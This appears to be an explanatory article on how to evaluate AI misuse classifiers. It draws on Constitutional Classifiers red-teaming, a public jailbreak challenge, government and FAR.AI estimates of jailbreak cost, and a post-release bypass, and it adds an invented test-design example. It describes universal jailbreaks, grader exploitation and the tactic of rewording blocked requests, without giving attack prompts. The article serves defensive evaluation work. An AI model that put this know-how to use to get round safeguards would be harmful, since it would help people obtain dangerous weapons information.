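Suppose a malware author makes 20 versions of a program, checks them against a detector that catches 95% of versions on average, and releases one that it misses. The detector then misses every copy of that file until its developers update it. If each version's result were independent, the chance that at least one gets through would be 64%. Versions of one program tend to pass or fail together, so the true chance could be far from 64%. But whenever malware authors check first, the files that reach users come from the few that the detector misses.

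Malware archives already reflect this kind of selection against the antivirus engines in use at the time. Malware authors may have checked some of the EMBER2024 files that no engine flagged at first, although others may simply have been new. Comparing a new detector with those engines therefore favors the detector, because malware authors could have tested their files against the engines but not against a detector still in development. That advantage disappears if a company later sells the detector.

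Chatbot users can search in a similar way, by rewording a blocked request and sending it again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### A fixed test and a public challenge

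Anthropic has published results from fixed tests and live attackers for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use it to generate example prompts and answers, and the developers train two classifiers on these examples. One screens the user's prompt. The other scores the answer as Claude writes it, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

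Sharma and colleagues first paid outsiders to attack (red-team) a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine met that standard on more than six questions.

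In exchange for this robustness, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, more than any company could accept. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the best reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the automated grader, so many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the software around the classifier, which let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Running a fixed set of prompts through the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

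The researchers then reran a sample of the participants' prompts on improved classifiers. These let fewer attacks through than the prototype had, while refusing only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may not be representative, because the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype. The same warning applies to a time-ordered test, which also runs old attacks against a new classifier.

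The study's main fixed test covered only chemical weapons and used a large set of generated jailbreaks. The set included 5,681 held-out prompts that used techniques absent from the training data, some of them designed to get past classifiers. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Running the model took 23.7% more compute. The 4.4% figure may slightly understate how often attacks succeed, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which included the held-out prompts.

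No technique in this test produced answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants got all eight answers on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

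The two results are compatible because the 4.4% is an average over many attacks, and a few attacks work on many questions while most work on none. If every attack instead had an independent 4.4% chance on each question, the chance of one attack succeeding on all eight would be about 1 in 70 billion. People who are free to experiment can search for the few attacks that work widely. Once they find one, it matters little to them that the classifier blocks over 95% of the others.

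Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in response to what it saw. But the challenge was short, and people who intended to build a weapon had little reason to reveal their best methods.

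Counting only universal jailbreaks can hide smaller failures. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every stage of a long process. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. It fits novices better than people with some training, who may fill in the missing steps themselves.

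### Cheaper classifiers with fewer known flaws

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test the original design and three successors. The first successor, an exchange classifier, judges the answer together with the prompt. The second adds a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The third uses a probe for the first screening, which sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the next stage. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

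| System | Red-team queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Live traffic refused | Added compute (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

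The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, and would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the systems guarded different versions of Claude, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the prize rules between rounds. The trend is toward better security, but more testing could easily change the ranking of the last three systems.

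The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the original design's, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves measured at 0.073% of live traffic. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it compares the final system with the first version's 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals in a small sample. In the same comparison that gives a drop of a third, the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

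The result of red-teaming also depends on who takes part. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody had found one for the final system after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, when Cunningham and colleagues published their results. The two-stage system's history is a good reason to conclude only that these red-teamers didn't find one, since others might.

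### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Government evaluators attack the safeguards of many companies, so they can compare systems in a way that a single developer cannot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records vulnerabilities in every one. But finding them now takes more effort. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier.

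A large ratio can still mean a modest amount of work, since forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed rose "from minutes to several hours" over several generations of models. The 40-fold figure also describes only one pair of systems and one kind of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, attributes the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. According to the talk, robustness also varies widely between subjects and providers, so a model that is well protected against requests about biological weapons may be much easier to misuse in other ways.

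FAR.AI found the same unevenness in its own tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An automated tool combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and sent them to four leading models.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
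|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |

The researchers ran the same attacks against each model, which makes the comparison fair but more like a fixed test than a determined opponent. The figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI therefore treats a good result as a minimum standard and does not certify any of the models as secure. The $14,000 figure applies only to an attacker who searches the way this tool does.

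### Updating a classifier after release

Claude Fable 5 is also an example of how a provider can respond when someone gets past a released classifier. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and according to The Decoder, no universal jailbreak was known then. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model starting on June 12. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it suspended the model for everyone.

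The cause was a bypass reported by Amazon. Anthropic considered it minor because the demonstration had found only a few simple, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation independently tested the new safeguards, according to the Miami Herald, and the model returned on July 1.

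The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This shows that Anthropic closed that gap, but the technique is older than the classifier, so the result doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find another. Since the update, the classifier also flags ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The statement gives no test results, so it does not show whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, raised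 too many false alarms or both. It does imply that a detection rate adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, because a missed request does more harm when the model can give more dangerous help.

### Advantages for attackers and defenders

A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every attempt to attack it, whereas malware authors can test files on a copy of an antivirus product that its maker cannot observe. In Anthropic's public challenge, the average participant held almost 900 chats. In ordinary use, that many suspicious chats from one account would give the provider a chance to investigate and close the account before an attack succeeded. Red-teaming programmes usually leave out this defence because they invite people to keep trying, so their results may understate how well the whole system works.

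It is unclear how much this helps in practice. People whose accounts are closed can open new ones, and providers have to find the real attackers among many false alarms. If a provider handles ten million conversations a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, it has to review 5,000 conversations a day, most of them probably harmless.

Providers can also replace a classifier for all their users at once, while an antivirus update has to reach each computer. But a late correction helps a provider less, because it cannot take back instructions that someone has already read, whereas an updated antivirus product can still remove a previously missed file from infected computers.

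Attackers benefit from quick feedback. A refusal arrives within seconds, and Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when its classifier has blocked a request. This is fair to people with harmless requests, but attackers also learn which attempts failed. They can automate the search for jailbreaks, as FAR.AI did. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak could cost as little as $24 for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5.

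Malware authors can run a disguised program to check that it still works, but novices who get instructions for making a chemical weapon may be unable to tell whether the instructions are right. Attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Because the loss already varies so much between attacks, they expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

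The provider's advantages all depend on the attacker using its model. If Claude refuses, the attacker can try a model with weaker safeguards, so the estimated $14,000 cost of breaking the strongest models matters less while a capable alternative costs $58 to break. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the provider can't see the queries, update the classifier or ban the user. AISI's 2025 report put open-weight models only four to eight months behind the leading proprietary ones.

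### The risk from ordinary users

Adaptive tests may overstate the risk from ordinary users, most of whom lack the skill and patience of a paid red-teamer. Only four of the 339 people who volunteered for Anthropic's challenge got answers to all eight questions. Many people who want help with something harmful will ask plainly, copy a popular jailbreak or give up after a few refusals. A test on real traffic is a better guide to how often a classifier will stop these people than an expert's best attack.

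Which result matters more depends on the harm. Damage from spam or petty fraud grows with the number of successful requests, so a classifier that blocks 95% of attempts prevents most of the damage, even if an expert can bypass it at will. For a biological weapon, a single success could be catastrophic, so a high average block rate over ordinary users provides little assurance.

Experts' discoveries can also spread. The simulated users in JailbreaksOverTime mostly reused popular templates, and some of the successful attacks in FAR.AI's tests were built from material that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. The next person may need only a minute to copy a method that took an expert days to develop, unless the provider learns about it and blocks it first. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to do this for the Fable 5 bypass, but the model was offline for nearly all of that time.

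## Designing a test that avoids these errors

A developer can avoid most of these errors by adding precautions to an ordinary benchmark one at a time. This table shows invented figures for an imaginary company that runs a chatbot. At the end of June, the company trains a misuse classifier on prompts from its own logs and four public collections, and it wants to know how well the classifier will work from July to December. Each of the first six tests in the table keeps the precautions of the tests above it.

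| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Random split | 99% of harmful prompts caught |
| Training prompts older than test prompts | 96% |
| Training labels also frozen at the end of June | 92% |
| Copies and shared templates removed | 84% |
| Whole sources held out | 71% |
| Sample relabelled under a dated policy | 69% |
| Red team with 40 hours per person | 25% of harmful requests still blocked |

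For simplicity, the false positive rate is 0.1% in each of the first six rows. In a real test it would probably change from row to row, so the company should choose its threshold before July and report both rates. The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. For example, if the company removed copies first, putting the prompts in date order might lower the score by less.

### Three dates for every prompt

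The company records the dates when someone first used or posted each prompt, when the company collected it, and when the prompt received its current label. With a cut-off at the end of June, these dates determine how the company can use each prompt.

| Prompt | Created | Collected | Labelled | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March | April | May | Training |
| B | March | April | May, revised in September | Training, with the May label |
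| C | March | August | September | Neither |
| D | August | September | October | Test |

Prompt C already existed in June, but the company didn't have it, so training on it would be time leakage. Since it isn't a new attack either, the company can score prompts like it separately to see how many older attacks the classifier misses. The company can label test prompts as late as it likes.

The cut-off should apply to everything that shapes the classifier, including its threshold and any language model that wrote or labelled training prompts. It should also apply to the language model the classifier is built on, because that model's training text may describe later jailbreaks. If the company has no version of that model from before July, it should report this as a possible source of leakage.

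The company could get the dates right more simply by running the finished classifier silently on live traffic from July, storing its scores and labeling the prompts later. Miller and colleagues point out that a test of a system in production cannot use labels from the future, and they cite an earlier evaluation of a deployed detector for malicious PDF files. But the company would have to wait six months for the result. The test also couldn't show how attackers respond to being blocked, because the classifier would block nobody while it ran.

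### Copies on both sides of the cut-off

Splitting prompts by date does not remove copies. If someone posts a jailbreak in May and someone else pastes it into the chatbot in August, a split between those dates puts almost identical prompts in the training and test sets.

One way to find copies is to list every run of five consecutive words in each prompt and compare the lists:

similarity = runs found in both prompts ÷ distinct runs found in either prompt

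If two prompts have 100 distinct runs each and share 80, their similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or about 0.67. The company has to choose a cut-off and should check some pairs on either side of it by hand.

Two prompts that combine the same short jailbreak template with different long requests can score low on this measure, so the company should also separate templates from requests and compare the templates alone. Piet and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to do this in their monitor, with 95% accuracy. Comparing templates may still miss reworded ones.

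In the invented example, half of the 3,000 harmful test prompts reuse a template from the training data. The classifier catches all of these and 84% of the rest, which gives 92% overall. Both the 92% and the 84% are worth reporting, because the 92% better estimates the share of harmful prompts caught when people often copy known jailbreaks, and the 84% better estimates it for templates that are not in the training data.

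The company then splits the remaining 1,500 harmful prompts by month. The classifier catches 90% in July, then 88%, 85%, 83%, 80% and finally 78% in December. The monthly results show that the classifier is getting worse, which neither the 84% average nor a summary such as Area Under Time would reveal. The cause could be new jailbreaks or a change in who uses the chatbot.

### New sources and dated policies

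So far, every source in the test has also supplied training prompts. To measure how much the classifier relies on familiar sources, the company retrains it five times on data from before July, leaving out one source each time, and tests each version on later prompts from the missing source. The detection rate falls to 71%.

This step catches classifiers that rely on a prompt's source, unless a similar collection stays in the training data. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, which is a coarser test but removes similar collections together. A company that will screen only its own chatbot's traffic may reasonably give more weight to the 84%, because its logs will be a familiar source.

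All these scores still depend on the test labels, so the company checks a random sample of 400 test prompts labelled harmful. The classifier caught 284 of them, or 71%. Annotators who haven't seen the classifier's outputs relabel the sample under the written policy in force on a stated date. They judge 40 of the prompts harmless, including 36 that the classifier had flagged. Those 36 now count as false alarms, and the classifier's catch rate becomes 248 of the remaining 360, or 69%.

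The score would have risen if the classifier had let all 40 of those prompts through, because its detection rate would then have been 284 out of 360, or 79%. Relabelling shows how much a result depends on the policy, but not which policy is right. The company should report the scores before and after relabelling, the policy's date and how often the annotators disagreed.

### A realistic share of harmful prompts

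Because precision and F1 change with the base rate, the third constraint in TESSERACT, the study by Kan and colleagues, requires a realistic share of malware in the test set. If δ is the share of malware in the test set and σ is the estimated share in real use, then

δ ≈ σ

Kan and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule. They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, first with 10% malware in the test set and then with 90%, which they reached by randomly discarding harmless apps. F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.53. Recall stayed about the same because the malware was the same, but precision rose because fewer harmless apps could cause false alarms. When the training data was also 90% malware, F1 was 0.80.

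The constraint applies only to the test set. Developers may choose whatever mixture works best for training, and Kan and colleagues found that more malware in training raises recall and lowers precision. The right share of malware in the test set varies by field. About 10% is reasonable for Android apps, but Kan and colleagues note that malware is the majority in data on software downloads.

Harmful prompts probably make up a far smaller share of a chatbot's traffic than of a balanced test set. Suppose a million prompts include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 harmful prompts and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 ÷ 1,095, or about 9%. On a balanced test set, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

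In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *b* × *r* ÷ [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

The next table applies this formula to a million prompts, with the same classifier throughout.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 900 | 99.1% |
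| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the company closes an account after a single flag, it will punish more than ten harmless users for every harmful one. If a flag only leads to a closer check, making 1,095 checks to find 95 harmful prompts may be a good use of time. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, suggests this kind of tiered detection, with cheap automated scans first and human checks afterwards.

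A test set that matched a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would need ten million prompts to include 1,000 harmful ones. The company can instead measure the detection rate and the false positive rate on separate samples and combine them with the formula. This works only if the harmless sample is large and resembles real traffic. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the company would expect only ten false alarms. A count of ten is compatible with an actual false positive rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which would put precision from about 17% down to 5%.

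The base rate is also uncertain. A random sample of 30,000 prompts would contain about three harmful ones, too few to estimate the rate well, so the company should report precision for several plausible base rates.

Undiscovered harmful prompts can change the detection rate too. Suppose annotators check 10,000 random prompts labelled harmless and find one that is harmful. This suggests about 100 mislabelled prompts in the full million, although a single case is weak evidence. If the classifier missed them all, its detection rate would be about 48% instead of 95%.

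### An adaptive test with a stated budget

In the company's last test, people try to get past the classifier. The company should state how much effort they are allowed, because an attack success rate means little without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure success against effort. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the danger in question. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of answered requests against the time spent. An answer as helpful as the unguarded model's counts as 1, and a partial answer counts as a fraction.

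In the invented example, four red-teamers each spend 40 hours on 20 requests. On average, they have answers to two requests after one hour, seven after ten hours and 15 after 40 hours. The company could truthfully report that it blocked 90%, 65% or 25% of the requests. The right figure depends on how long real attackers would keep trying, so the company should publish the whole curve of requests blocked against hours spent.

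Account bans make such a test harder to run, because a banned red-teamer stops finding flaws. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open and adding a time penalty for each ban that would have happened. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If getting one takes four hours and a red-teamer would have been banned three times, 12 hours are added, so 40 hours of work count as 52.

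When reporting the red team's budget, the company should document the team's goal and its members' expertise, resources, access and time, as NIST recommends. It should also report the number of queries and whether the red-teamers could tell when the classifier had flagged a prompt.

Real attackers may have more time or skill than the company can pay for. NIST suggests making up for this by giving the red team more access or an easier task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests telling the red team exactly how the defences work, or loosening the thresholds so the system is easier to attack. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, so they don't share blind spots.

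An adaptive test does not replace the earlier steps, because it poorly predicts how many ordinary users the classifier will stop. Fomin also considers held-out sources and adaptive attacks complementary tests. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps looking for new methods on social media and black markets after release, and the developer has to respond before its risk estimate passes a set limit.

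### Practical objections

Dated test sets are often small, which makes monthly results noisy. With 250 harmful prompts a month, a detection rate of 84% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points. If those prompts use only 25 templates, and the classifier catches either all or none of the prompts with a given template, the margin is about 14 points. The company should count templates as well as prompts. It can also combine months into quarters and repeat the test with different cut-off dates.

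Statistical models that account for differences in difficulty between test items can also help. NIST tested this approach with 22 language models and three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3 (2026). It gave correct estimates of accuracy and measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but it can't make up for a test set that lacks new attacks.

Lower noise is also a weak reason to prefer a random split. With 3,000 harmful test prompts, the random split's 99% would have a margin of error of only about 0.4 points, but it is 15 points higher than the 84% measured on later prompts with new templates. More data from the same random split would reduce the margin of error but not the 15-point gap.

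The best test data is real traffic, which companies usually cannot share. Piet and colleagues gave privacy restrictions as the reason for building their dataset from public sources. A company can still run the test internally and publish monthly counts, error rates and its exact procedure. For an independent result, outsiders can run the classifier where the data is held. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun testing models on data that their developers have not had access to. The programme starts with models that process images and text, so it does not yet provide such a test for misuse classifiers, but the same arrangement could work for them. Keeping the data private also reduces the risk that someone trains on it. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the labels unless the company lets them inspect a sample.

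Random splits remain useful for some questions, but it is a mistake to use their results as forecasts. Kan and colleagues consider cross-validation sound for detecting overfitting and for estimating performance when the data does not change over time. A random split is also an easy first check, because a classifier that fails on prompts like its training data is unlikely to do well on new ones.

Adaptive tests are hard to repeat because red-teamers learn from experience and different teams think of different attacks. The company can make comparisons fairer by keeping the requests, budget and grading rules the same and by having several people work independently. If it compares two classifiers, half the red-teamers should start with one and half with the other. It should also save every successful attack and replay it against later versions, which is easy to repeat but doesn't replace new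 red-teaming.

Regular retraining made decay nearly unimportant in JailbreaksOverTime. But Miller and colleagues found that labels from the future can inflate the score of a regularly retrained detector too, so a company that retrains should test the whole update process. At the end of each month, it trains a new version using only the prompts and labels it has by then, and tests that version on the following month. If the results stay level, decay may not matter much for that product. Retraining still comes too late to stop an attack that does serious harm the first time someone uses it.

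### What published guidance requires

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers adaptive testing in more detail than dates and data splits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing protections against misuse. A developer states what the protections must achieve and against whom, lists those protections, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and plan are enough. The evidence can include red-teaming and tests on existing datasets, and the institute wants third parties to gather or assess it.

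GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends shared benchmarks, false positive rates on harmless prompts, and standard reports of how easily people can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers its model, because the safeguards may differ.

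NIST's 2025 draft recommends red-teaming and periodic checks of misuse detection. It also advises developers to avoid overlap between training data and the data used to test a model's capabilities, and to measure any overlap that remains. But these recommendations don't mention time-ordered splits, dated training labels or held-out sources, and neither do the AI Security Institute's five steps or GovAI's summary of its proposals.

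Guidance on benchmarks has the opposite gap. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers contaminated test data, sample size and whether results carry over to real use. It also recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, but it excludes tests of safeguards, even automated ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a similar draft from January 2026 and says guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow.

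How often companies should repeat their tests is also unsettled. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed how often to monitor AI systems in use among its open questions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may come closest to requiring a realistic split. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. A developer that tested its classifier only on a random split would struggle to demonstrate this, but the network's description of the requirement does not specify how to divide the data.
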